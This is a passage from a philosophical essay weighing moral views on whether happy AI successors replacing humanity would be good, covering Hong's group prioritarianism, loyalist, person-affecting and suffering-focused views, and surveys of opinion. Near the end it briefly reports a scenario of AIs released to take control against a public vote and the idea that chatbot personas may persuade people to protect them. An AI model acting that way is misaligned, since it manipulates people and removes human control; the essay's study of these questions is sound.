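*Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) develops a view that favours the shared world even though it values only well-being. Ordinary prioritarianism gives extra weight to worse-off individuals, which does not rule out replacing humans one at a time. Hong gives the extra weight to worse-off groups. In one of his examples, the same land could be used for a nature preserve, which would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, or a shopping mall, which would give 1,000 people 1 unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many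 people would think it worse to wipe out the bears. Hong explains this as fairness to a group that has very little.

For a population *X* of humans and AIs, his formula is:

*O*(*X*) = *g*(*w*<sub>s</sub>(*x*<sub>s</sub>)) + *g*(*w*<sub>h</sub>(*x*<sub>h</sub>))

Here *x*<sub>s</sub> and *x*<sub>h</sub> are the percentages of all resources that go to AIs and humans, and *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>h</sub> turn those shares into each group's total well-being. The function *g* is concave, so each extra unit of well-being adds less value the more a group already has.

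Hong considers the case where *g* is the square root and AIs are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. The value to maximize is √(1,000*x*<sub>s</sub>) + √*x*<sub>h</sub>, where the AIs' share *x*<sub>s</sub> and the human share *x*<sub>h</sub> add up to 100. Giving humans more raises this value until their share is a thousandth of the AIs' share, so the best human share is 100/1,001, or about 0.1%. If AIs were 10,000 times as efficient, it would be about 0.01%, the share Shulman and Bostrom proposed for other reasons.

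Shared world is therefore almost exactly the ideal division.

| World | Value from AIs | Value from humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world | 316.1 | 0.3 | 316.4 |
| Valuable succession | 316.2 | 0 | 316.2 |
| Humans only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Modest human survival | 0 | Just above 0 | Just above 0 |
| Empty succession | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The square root is undefined for negative well-being, so suffering succession needs a separate rule, but any reasonable one would put it last.)

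The group prioritarian formula gives us only a weak reason to keep some humans. Shared world scores about 0.16 points higher than valuable succession and about 306 points higher than the humans-only world. If we scale the view so that empty succession is worth 0 and shared world 100, as in extinction-to-best scaling, valuable succession is worth 99.95 and the humans-only world 3.2. A person unsure between group prioritarianism and strict loyalism would then rank valuable succession above the humans-only world only if her credence in group prioritarianism exceeded about 51%. The threshold was 50% with the impartial view in place of group prioritarianism.

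The new view has more effect on which world ranks first. Someone who divides her credence between group prioritarianism and the impartial view would rank the shared world first unless she gave the impartial view more than about a third of her credence.

A more concave function gives humans a larger share. Hong says a natural logarithm makes the best division close to 50–50. But humans only still doesn't rank near the top. If we add 1 to each group's well-being before taking the logarithm, so that a missing group counts as 0, an even split scores about 14.8, shared world 11.6, valuable succession 11.5 and humans only 4.6. Without the added 1, a missing group would count as minus infinity, and valuable succession would tie with humans only.

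The best division also depends on how we count groups. If each individual is a separate group, Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. With the square root, treating 200 human nations as separate groups would raise humanity's ideal share to about 17%, while recognising ten kinds of AI would cut it to about 0.01%. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in well-being. He also says we can't identify these groups without relying on our judgements about which distributions are better. That seems reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for persuading someone who doubts that humans as a group have a claim to anything.

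### When Hong's worlds are incomparable

Because *g* is concave, Hong's formula gives a higher total value when a group splits in two. Suppose a population with 1,000 units of well-being begins to oppress its bald members slightly, so that bald and non-bald people become separate groups with just under 500 and exactly 500 units. If *g* is the square root, total value rises from 31.6 to nearly 44.7. Hong finds this ridiculous, so he adds the principle that populations with different groups are incomparable.

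This principle changes what his view implies about the six worlds. Humans already exist, so any future with conscious AIs contains both groups at some time, even if the humans later die out. Valuable succession and shared world are therefore comparable, and shared world is better. But the humans-only world contains just one group, so it is neither better nor worse than valuable succession, nor equally good. Modest human survival and empty succession are also incomparable with valuable succession, because each contains only one group with well-being (the machines in empty succession feel nothing). The high score for valuable succession against humans only comes from the formula alone, and Hong's full view does not support it.

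Hong considers a weaker principle, on which the effect on groups is only one of several things that matter. Under this principle, we could say that oppressing bald people makes the world worse. But total well-being could then matter too, and it might count in favour of replacing humanity. He prefers the stronger principle for the sake of humanity's survival.

### Legacy loyalism

A loyalist might care less about human bodies than about continuing what humans have started. This view, which we can call legacy loyalism, counts successors as heirs if they carry on enough of human life, so valuable succession is then a partial loss instead of a complete one. A commenter in the online discussion *There are two moral worldviews* expresses this attitude by saying that, before accepting any successor, they would want to meet it and feel the kind of joy that comes from watching a child play and learn.

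In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher gives a philosophical reason for counting AIs as heirs. He starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that our lives get much of their meaning from the people who will live after us. Scheffler imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but everyone else will die 30 days after you do. Searching for a cancer cure, for example, would then seem much less worthwhile. He also imagines that everyone alive becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but he thinks people would still despair, which suggests that we care about future strangers as well as our own families.

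Danaher infers that these future people need not share our genes, as long as they think and perceive much as we do, share many of our values, and pursue similar projects in science, art and morality. Artificial offspring could do all this, and if they were less prone to disease, they might continue our projects for longer than biological children would.

His conclusion is about what gives meaning to our lives now, not about which world is best. He also says we could have artificial and biological offspring at the same time. His argument therefore gives loyalists a reason to value heirs, but not to prefer valuable succession over shared world, where both lines continue. A legacy loyalist might even rank shared world above humans only. The impartial and loyalist views would then agree on that order, and no split of credence between them could reverse it.

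Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humanity as a whole is valuable in itself, so the universe would be worse off without it. They think that if climate change or incurable viruses were slowly driving us to extinction, we should try, as a fallback, to pass on some of that value to AI successors that are at least conscious or rational.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper, doubts that rational but unconscious successors would preserve much of value. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote brilliant novels. The case is much better for conscious successors that inherited our good qualities. The commentary also describes a "benign" kind of extinction, in which the human species disappears but its members survive by becoming posthuman. A legacy loyalist could reasonably rate that well above a world in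 which every human dies and others take over.

These writers support giving valuable succession a middling score, but none of them says how large it should be. The score depends heavily on what makes a successor an heir. *Losing the Future*, an essay about the dangers of superintelligence, says future beings need not look human and could even have five eyes, but they must care about one another and live full lives. It would count galaxies of tiny brains feeling only pleasure as a tragedy. Valuable succession meets this standard because its AIs have friends and projects. But its description doesn't specify that those projects continue ours, so the AIs could be admirable and have no interest in anything humans did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who thinks successors could preserve humanity's prospects needs to define continuity, and a legacy loyalist has to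 do so before scoring this world.

Suppose she gives valuable succession a value of 50, halfway between empty succession and humans only, and keeps the strict loyalist's values for the other worlds. Under variance normalization, valuable succession then beats humans only when credence in the impartial view exceeds 47%, instead of 62%. It also beats modest human survival on both views, so it ranks third at worst.

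### Harsher loyalism

A harsher loyalist would hold that the successors' flourishing makes our replacement worse. Suppose she scores valuable succession at −20 and still scores empty succession and suffering succession at 0. The table shows the credence in the impartial view above which valuable succession outranks each world under variance normalization.

| World | Legacy loyalism (50) | Strict loyalism (0) | Harsher loyalism (−20) |
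|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering succession | Always | Any above 0% | 13% |
| Empty succession | Always | Any above 0% | 23% |
| Modest human survival | Always | 39% | 47% |
| Humans only | 47% | 62% | 64% |
| Shared world | 99.86% | 99.93% | 99.94% |

Valuable succession now ranks last when credence in the impartial view is below 13%, and fifth from 13% to 23%. The 13% threshold arises because suffering succession scores 0.43 standard deviations above valuable succession on the harsher loyalist view and 2.91 below it on the impartial view. The thresholds also depend on the method. Under the Borda rule, valuable succession would rank last below 23% and fifth from 23% to 27%. Under MEC, if the two views agreed on how much better the humans-only world is than an empty universe, valuable succession would fall below empty succession only when credence in the impartial view was under 0.02%.

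Harsher loyalism, which ranks an empty universe above one with happy AIs, seems to have no published defenders. Opponents of succession usually describe only a preference for their own kind over AIs. *Why I am not a successionist*, for example, ranks worthy AI successors above no successors.

One could try to defend the view by comparing the AIs to intruders who seize a family's house. It may seem worse for the intruders to enjoy living there than for the house to stand empty, but only because they stole it. The ranking of the six worlds leaves out how humanity ended, and the comparison would not apply if the last humans had invited the AIs to take over.

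The view also implies that miserable successors would be better than happy ones, as any loyalist view must if it ranks valuable succession alone in last place. A less spiteful version could hold that any conscious successor is worse than none, and give suffering succession −20 as well. Valuable succession would then rank above suffering succession at any credence in the impartial view above zero, but still below empty succession at credences under 22%.

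### Person-affecting views

If humanity ended, people now alive could die early, and future people who would have had good lives would never exist. Person-affecting views favour "making people happy" over "making happy people", in the slogan Hong quotes. They treat early deaths as a serious harm, but many of them do not treat the absence of future people as a harm.

The rank such a view gives valuable succession therefore depends on how humans are replaced. If only people alive now count and AIs killed everyone next year, valuable, empty and suffering succession would be equally bad, because the same people would lose the same years of life in each. The three worlds with humans would be better, as long as people now alive survived in them. A loyalist who cares only whether humanity survives would rank the worlds the same way.

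If humans instead had fewer children each generation until none were left, people alive now might do equally well in all six worlds. A view that counts only people alive now would then have no effect on the ranking. The last generations might still be harmed, as Scheffler's infertility example suggests, but the view would leave out most of that harm because it would fall on people not yet born.

Concern for existing people can even support taking a high risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, since without it everyone now alive will die of ageing or something else. He finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, using models that include progress in safety research, discounting of later years and differences in quality of life. A much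 cruder calculation shows why. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill them at once or give them 1,000 good years, developing it increases their expected years of life whenever the risk of death is below 96%. A person who accepts this reasoning could agree with the loyalist that a violent succession would be terrible, and still favour developing superintelligence despite the risk of one.

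### Strong and weak versions

Hong calls a person-affecting view strong if it holds that a world can be better only if it is better for someone. The theory that resisted the replacement sequence is one example. On such a view, coming into existence is not a benefit, so the happy AIs in valuable succession are no better off than they would have been in empty succession. Setting aside effects on people now alive, valuable succession is therefore not better than empty succession.

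This does not imply that the two worlds are equally good, as an argument by Hong about a different pair of populations shows.

1. Suppose that valuable succession and empty succession are equally good.
2. Imagine a third world with the same AIs as valuable succession, in which each of them is even happier. This world is better than valuable succession, because it is better for all of them.
3. The happier world must then be better than empty succession too.
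4. But nobody in the happier world is better off than in empty succession, so on a strong view it can't be better.

The assumption in step 1 must be false, so the worlds are incomparable. Hong thinks a strong view can avoid the contradiction only by treating any two different populations as incomparable.

A pair of incomparable worlds raises a problem for someone with credence in several views. The strong view does not rank valuable succession below empty succession, so the limit on last place, as defined above, still holds. But a stricter rule might count the views as agreeing only if they all rank the same world at least as high as the other. Under that rule, even 1% credence in the strong view would remove the limit. If the overall ranking also had to leave a pair unranked whenever one view did, someone 99% confident in the impartial view couldn't say that valuable succession was better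 than an empty universe.

It seems better to leave out the strong person-affecting view and weight the other views in proportion to their credences. Suppose someone has 50% credence in the strong view, 30% in the impartial view and 20% in the strict loyalist view. Without the strong view, the impartial view has 60% of the weight and the strict loyalist view has 40%. Valuable succession then ranks third under variance normalization, because the impartial view would need 62% of the weight for it to overtake humans only. This method is straightforward only if the strong view doesn't rank any of the six worlds against each other. If it ranked some pairs but not others, comparing worlds two at a time could produce cycles.

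Strong views are hard to accept for other reasons. Exploiting the environment can change who will exist, as in Shiller's example of global warming. In Hong's version, the people who exist after exploitation have a well-being of 50, while conservation would have led to different people with a well-being of 100. Yet exploitation doesn't count as worse on a strong view.

Weak person-affecting views avoid this result by treating benefits to particular people as only one of several things that matter. On these views, the higher well-being under conservation can count in its favour, but so can the much higher well-being of AI successors count in favour of replacement. A weak view may therefore rank valuable succession above or below humans only, depending on how much weight it gives each consideration.

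### Suffering-focused views

Suffering-focused views give more importance to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some imply that an empty world could be better than a populated one. The philosopher Simon Knutsson discusses this possibility in an essay, including the claim that it would have been better for the world never to have existed than for history to have happened as it did.

The AIs in valuable succession have good lives, but they can still suffer, for example when they lose friends or their projects fail. How a suffering-focused view ranks their world against empty succession depends on how much they suffer and how much happiness can make up for it.

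- If the AIs never suffer, a view that counts only suffering treats the two worlds as equally good.
- If they suffer at all and no amount of happiness can make up for it, empty succession is better, however happy they are.
- If happiness can make up for suffering, empty succession is better only when the suffering is heavy enough or the view gives it enough extra weight.

For example, suppose valuable succession contains 101 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, which gives the usual total of 100. Someone who thinks suffering is ten times as important as happiness would value it at 91 and still prefer it to empty succession. She would prefer empty succession only if she thought suffering was more than 101 times as important.

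The philosopher David Benatar reaches a conclusion similar to the second case, but for a different reason. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A being that never exists therefore avoids pain and misses nothing. His argument is mainly about humans, but it would apply equally to AIs that can feel pain.

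These views do not support the loyalist's position, since human lives contain suffering too. But a view that counts only suffering might still rank humans only above valuable succession. On the impartial scale, humans only has a total well-being of 0.1. If its suffering also comes to 0.1 units, valuable succession contains ten times as much, because its population is larger and each AI has a much more intense life. The ranking from best to worst is then empty succession, modest human survival, humans only, shared world, valuable succession and suffering succession. If designers could reduce the AIs' suffering below 0.1 units, valuable succession would move ahead of shared world and humans only.

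A suffering-focused view thus removes the limit on last place, but it may need a lot of credence to change the overall ranking. With the order just given, suffering succession accounts for nearly all of the view's spread, so after variance normalization the single unit of suffering in valuable succession counts for very little. Valuable succession then stays above empty succession unless credence in the suffering-focused view is more than about 50 times credence in the impartial view. If suffering succession is left off the list, the suffering in valuable succession counts for much more, and valuable succession falls below empty succession once the two views have roughly equal credence.

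## What credences in the two views are reasonable

All the methods for ranking valuable succession take a person's credences as given. Under variance normalization, for example, someone with 30% credence in the impartial view ranks valuable succession fourth, while someone with 65% credence ranks it second. Anyone using these methods therefore needs a separate reason for holding one credence rather than the other.

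### What makes a credence reasonable

A person's credence in a moral view can rest on arguments, intuitions about cases, the judgement of informed people, and how well the view fits with the person's other beliefs.

An argument passes credence from its premises to its conclusion. The replacement sequence has two main premises: that each replacement of one human by ten far happier AIs makes the world better, and that "better than" carries over from step to step. Suppose a person is 80% confident that each step is an improvement and 95% confident that "better than" carries over. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 25%, so she must be at least 75% confident in both together. If both are true, the world of 1,000 AIs is better than the world of 100 humans, which the strict loyalist view denies. Her credence in strict loyalism therefore can't exceed 25%. (This and the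 other calculations below are illustrative and do not come from the works discussed.)

Conversely, if she is 90% confident that the world without humans is worse, she can be at most 10% confident that both premises are true, and she must lower her confidence in at least one of them. Coherence requires her to revise either the premises or the denial of the conclusion, but she has to judge which is more credible.

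How much an intuition should change her credences depends on how likely she would be to have it if it were mistaken. Suppose she starts with equal credence in the two views and finds valuable succession horrifying. She thinks she had a 90% chance of reacting this way if the loyalist view is true and a 30% chance if the impartial view is true. By Bayes' rule, her credence in the impartial view should fall from 50% to 25%. If she then learns that evolution would probably have given her the same reaction whichever view is true, she might raise the 30% to 80%, and her credence in the impartial view should then be 47% instead of 25%.

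She should also consider how specific the two views are. Strict loyalism gives AI well-being no weight, which is a much stronger claim than that humanity's survival matters in its own right. She could be 60% confident that humanity's survival matters in its own right and think that, if it does, there is only a one in three chance that AI well-being counts for nothing. Her credence in strict loyalism would then be 20%. The impartial view is specific too, because it adds up well-being rather than averaging it or favouring the worse off. If she also gives that view 20%, she has 60% left for other views. The thresholds for two views apply to her only if those other views do not rank the six worlds, in which case the impartial view counts as having 50%.

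### Why a share of opinion is not a credence

A survey finding that 10% of people accept the impartial view would not by itself justify a credence of 10% in that view. Surveys usually record which view people favour, not how confident they are in it. Ten people who each had 60% credence in the impartial view would all choose it, so a pollster would report 100% support.

The right credence in a view can be far from the share of well-informed people who hold it. Suppose 100 people have studied the question, and each had a 60% chance of arriving at the truth, independently of the others. If 53 of them favour the loyalist view and 47 the impartial view, someone who began with equal credence in the two should become about 92% confident in loyalism, because each extra vote multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the loyalists have six more votes. If each person had only a 50% chance of being right, the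 vote should leave her credence at 50%. If most of them had learned their opinions from one another, the vote would be much weaker evidence than 100 separate judgements.

Nobody knows how reliable people's judgements about valuable succession are, because we can't check moral judgements the way we can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather. Other people's opinions are still evidence, especially if those people have thought about the right question.

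### What surveys have asked

Psychologists have tested what people think about human extinction using a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the deaths of the last 1% would make a greater difference than the deaths of the other 99%, because humanity would also lose its whole future, but he expected most people to disagree. Schubert (2018) explains in a talk that he and two colleagues asked people a slightly altered version of the question online to test this prediction.

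In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) report results from 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British student populations. Participants thought human extinction needed to be prevented, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity barely survived. Schubert and colleagues conclude that an important reason is that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering rather than the long-term consequences. Participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

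These results do little to support either the impartial or the loyalist view over the other. Both views imply that extinction without successors is far worse than near-extinction, since it destroys nearly all future well-being and ends humanity. Participants who thought mainly about the immediate victims were reasoning more like defenders of a person-affecting view. The finding about utopia also fits both views, because even a strict loyalist cares whether humanity would have flourished or merely survived. To separate the views, researchers would need to add an outcome in which happy AIs replace humanity and ask participants whether these successors make extinction less bad.

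Polls about AI often measure what people expect or which policies they want, which doesn't show how they would rank valuable succession. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% of whom thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone who holds the impartial view may still want to slow down because she fears successors that feel nothing or suffer, and a loyalist may want to go faster if she thinks AI will protect humanity from other dangers.

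Surveys of philosophers can mislead in another way. The PhilPapers survey asks professional philosophers about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, but consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can disagree about which outcomes are good. A consequentialist who thinks humanity's survival matters in itself could rank valuable succession near the bottom.

Even a direct question about replacement would need careful wording. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, as long as these are transformed versions of human beings. Such a person might welcome a future of uploaded human minds, even though it would have no more biological humans than the AI future they reject.

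The opinions of people who have written about extinction are similarly hard to classify. *Unpicking Extinction*, an overview of the online debate, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky fears misaligned AI will kill everyone and thinks this would be bad for the universe as well as for the victims, but that his position does not depend on preserving biological humans. Paul Christiano, another writer on AI risk, has considered whether superintelligent successors might be acceptable if our values could not survive any other way. Wanting to prevent human extinction therefore doesn't make someone a strict loyalist. Both writers seem closer to legacy loyalism, since they care about what successors would carry on.

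### Opinion inside AI companies

The guest commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites Andrew Critch, who runs an AI company and works part-time as a research scientist at UC Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be our moral superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter for survival.

These are one person's estimates, not survey results. In a 2024 post, Critch estimated more loosely that over 1% and perhaps as many as 10% of AI developers feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, but people who talk to a researcher known for his concern about extinction may not be typical of their profession.

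Even if the estimates are accurate, they do not measure support for the impartial view. A morally superior AI might behave better than we do without having more well-being, and fitness for survival is not a kind of well-being. Critch also describes people who accept human extinction because they dislike humanity, love an AI partner or see AIs as humanity's children. The last attitude is closer to legacy loyalism than to impartiality.

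Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports the same mixture of motives at an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. This reason appeals to inheritance rather than total well-being. Vox considers the successionist view highly influential, but we can't infer from the guests at such an event how common the view is elsewhere.

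AI Frontiers argues more broadly that total utilitarians are heavily over-represented at AI companies and that their influence is an "insider threat" to the public. Apart from Critch's estimates, its evidence is mostly personal and professional ties between company staff and effective altruism. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, but warns that they might one day have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of vast AI well-being, and that some utilitarians would then accept the risk of extinction.

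Part of this charge is plausible, since utilitarians hold two thirds of the seats in Rethink Priorities' model of effective altruists. But a connection to effective altruism does not show that a particular employee is a total utilitarian, and someone who leans towards total utilitarianism may still take other views seriously. Even at 90% credence in the impartial view, variance normalization and Nash bargaining both rank the shared world first, and humanity flourishes in that world. AI Frontiers anticipates this kind of reply, arguing that nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee humans their small share, and that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

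Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* offers another reply while answering similar criticism of effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists. It suggests that critics of these groups' strange thought experiments may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy. Philosophers often take a principle to its limit to test whether it is true, and describing a world full of happy AIs does not commit them to building one. This defends people who examine the case for replacement, but not people who accept its conclusion and could act on it.

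If utilitarians are concentrated in AI companies, that is not a reason to think their view true or false, but it does affect how much weight their agreement deserves. Treating each person's agreement as independent would exaggerate the evidence if they learned the view from the same few writers and friends.

### Can either view be explained away?

Critics of the loyalist view can offer an evolutionary debunking argument, which challenges a belief on the grounds that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Natural selection favoured people who protected their relatives and allies, so we should expect humans to feel loyal to their own kind even if humanity's survival had no value in itself.

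That explanation is incomplete. Our ancestors competed mainly with other humans, so selection would more readily produce loyalty to a family or a tribe than to a whole species. People who care about all of humanity have extended their concern well beyond the groups that evolution would have led them to protect. The argument also counts against the impartial view. Creatures that enjoyed food and avoided injury left more descendants, which could explain why we think pleasure is good and pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty, a defender of impartiality needs to explain why it does not also discredit her belief that well-being is valuable. She might answer that anyone in pain knows directly that pain is bad. That is a fairly good answer about pain, but it does not show that we should add up everyone's well-being and maximize the total.

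*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit 2025) offers a cultural explanation of why successionist ideas, which welcome the replacement of humanity by AI, might spread, setting aside whether they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet want to think of themselves as good. They may also dread extinction, grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all these tensions, because it lets them see themselves as heroes and the end of humanity as progress.

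According to Kulveit, people can assemble such a belief from ideas already in circulation. Some make humanity seem less worth saving, such as the idea that we are cruel apes who have ruined the planet. Others raise the standing of AIs, such as the idea that preferring humans is like racism or that AIs are our children. Others make succession seem inevitable. AI systems may spread these ideas too, since a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can lead people to protect it.

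A commenter objects that one could write much the same account of concern about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. Kulveit grants that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of pessimism about AI, and adds that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. If so, the fact that such an explanation weakens successionism is poor evidence against it, because the same kind of explanation would also weaken a true belief.

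His account is more useful as a warning to particular people. An AI developer who finds valuable succession appealing has a motive to do so, and should give her own reaction less weight than a philosopher with no stake in AI needs to. The warning also applies to loyalists, since someone who fears becoming obsolete has a motive to believe that no machine could matter as much as she does. In either case, debunking an intuition removes it as evidence but doesn't provide evidence for the opposite view.

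Critics of the impartial view often argue from its implications instead of its origins. Some say that if utilitarianism implies that replacing humanity is fine, we should reject utilitarianism. AI Frontiers uses the example of a "utility monster", a being that turns resources into well-being so efficiently that total utilitarianism would give it everything and leave nothing for humans. Most people find this appalling, and the commentary suggests that AIs could make it real. It also cites the physician Paul Farmer, who called it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his own daughter more than other children. Singer admires Farmer for this, but many readers would see it as a reason to doubt a theory that treats such love as a defect.

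Much of this horror is a reaction to acts. People who imagine the utility monster usually picture someone taking resources from living humans, and people who imagine replacement often picture a massacre. The relevant evidence for ranking worlds is how people react to a peaceful succession. That reaction may still be negative, as the family analogy suggests, but it is probably weaker.

Strict loyalism also has an appalling implication, that sparing any number of AIs from agony would not make up for the slightest loss to humanity. Anyone who rejects the impartial view because of the utility monster should hesitate before moving all her credence to strict loyalism. These cases give her more reason to take seriously milder views between the two, which value humanity's survival and also count the well-being of AIs.

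None of this evidence seems strong enough to justify near-certainty in either view. If the choice is only between the impartial and strict loyalist views, a credence in the impartial view between about 10% and 90% seems defensible. Someone outside that range would need an argument much stronger than the debunking explanations or the appeals to unwelcome implications.

### One person's uncertainty and many people's disagreement

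A method that suits one uncertain person may be unfair to a group of people who disagree. Suppose two towns of 100 residents have the same average credence in each view. In the uncertain town, every resident has 30% credence in the impartial view and 70% in the loyalist view. In the divided town, 30 residents are certain of the impartial view and 70 are certain of the loyalist view.

Suppose the residents of the uncertain town all use MEC with a unit on which the two views agree about the value of the humans-only world. They all rank valuable succession above humans only, because 30% is far above the 0.1% threshold. If those were the only options, they could choose valuable succession unanimously. Entering the divided town's shares into the same formula would produce the same ranking, but 70 residents would think it puts a world of no value above the best of the six. They could reasonably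 complain that their neighbours had overruled them on the survival of humanity.

Sepielli objects to equal say because nobody can be unfair to a theory. This objection does not apply to the divided town, where the loyalists are people, so equal influence is easier to justify for groups of citizens than for views in one person's mind. Majority rule is also easier to defend in the town. A vote of 51 to 49 can settle a public question because everyone had an equal chance to take part, but a person with 51% credence in a view has no comparable reason to ignore the other 49%.

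Real groups can also act strategically. A person has little reason to deceive herself about how much is at stake on each view, but residents of the divided town would gain influence under MEC by exaggerating their stakes. They could also make threats during a negotiation or refuse to honour its result.

A person's ranking of the worlds therefore does not settle what she may impose on others. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, but utilitarians inside AI companies release AIs capable of taking control because they expect this to lead to a better future. Even if one of these employees had carefully considered credences and an impeccable method for combining them, she would still be overriding a democratic decision on behalf of people who never agreed to that.

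Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so those who want AI succession would mainly have to rely on force or trickery. He also thinks people alive today have no right to make extinction-level decisions for all the humans who might come later. If he is right, even the unanimous residents of the uncertain town could not legitimately choose valuable succession. A defender of the impartial view could reply that keeping humanity going also decides who will exist, since the happy AIs would then never live. But extinction is irreversible, as *Unpicking Extinction* emphasises, whereas later generations may still be able to choose succession if humans postpone it.
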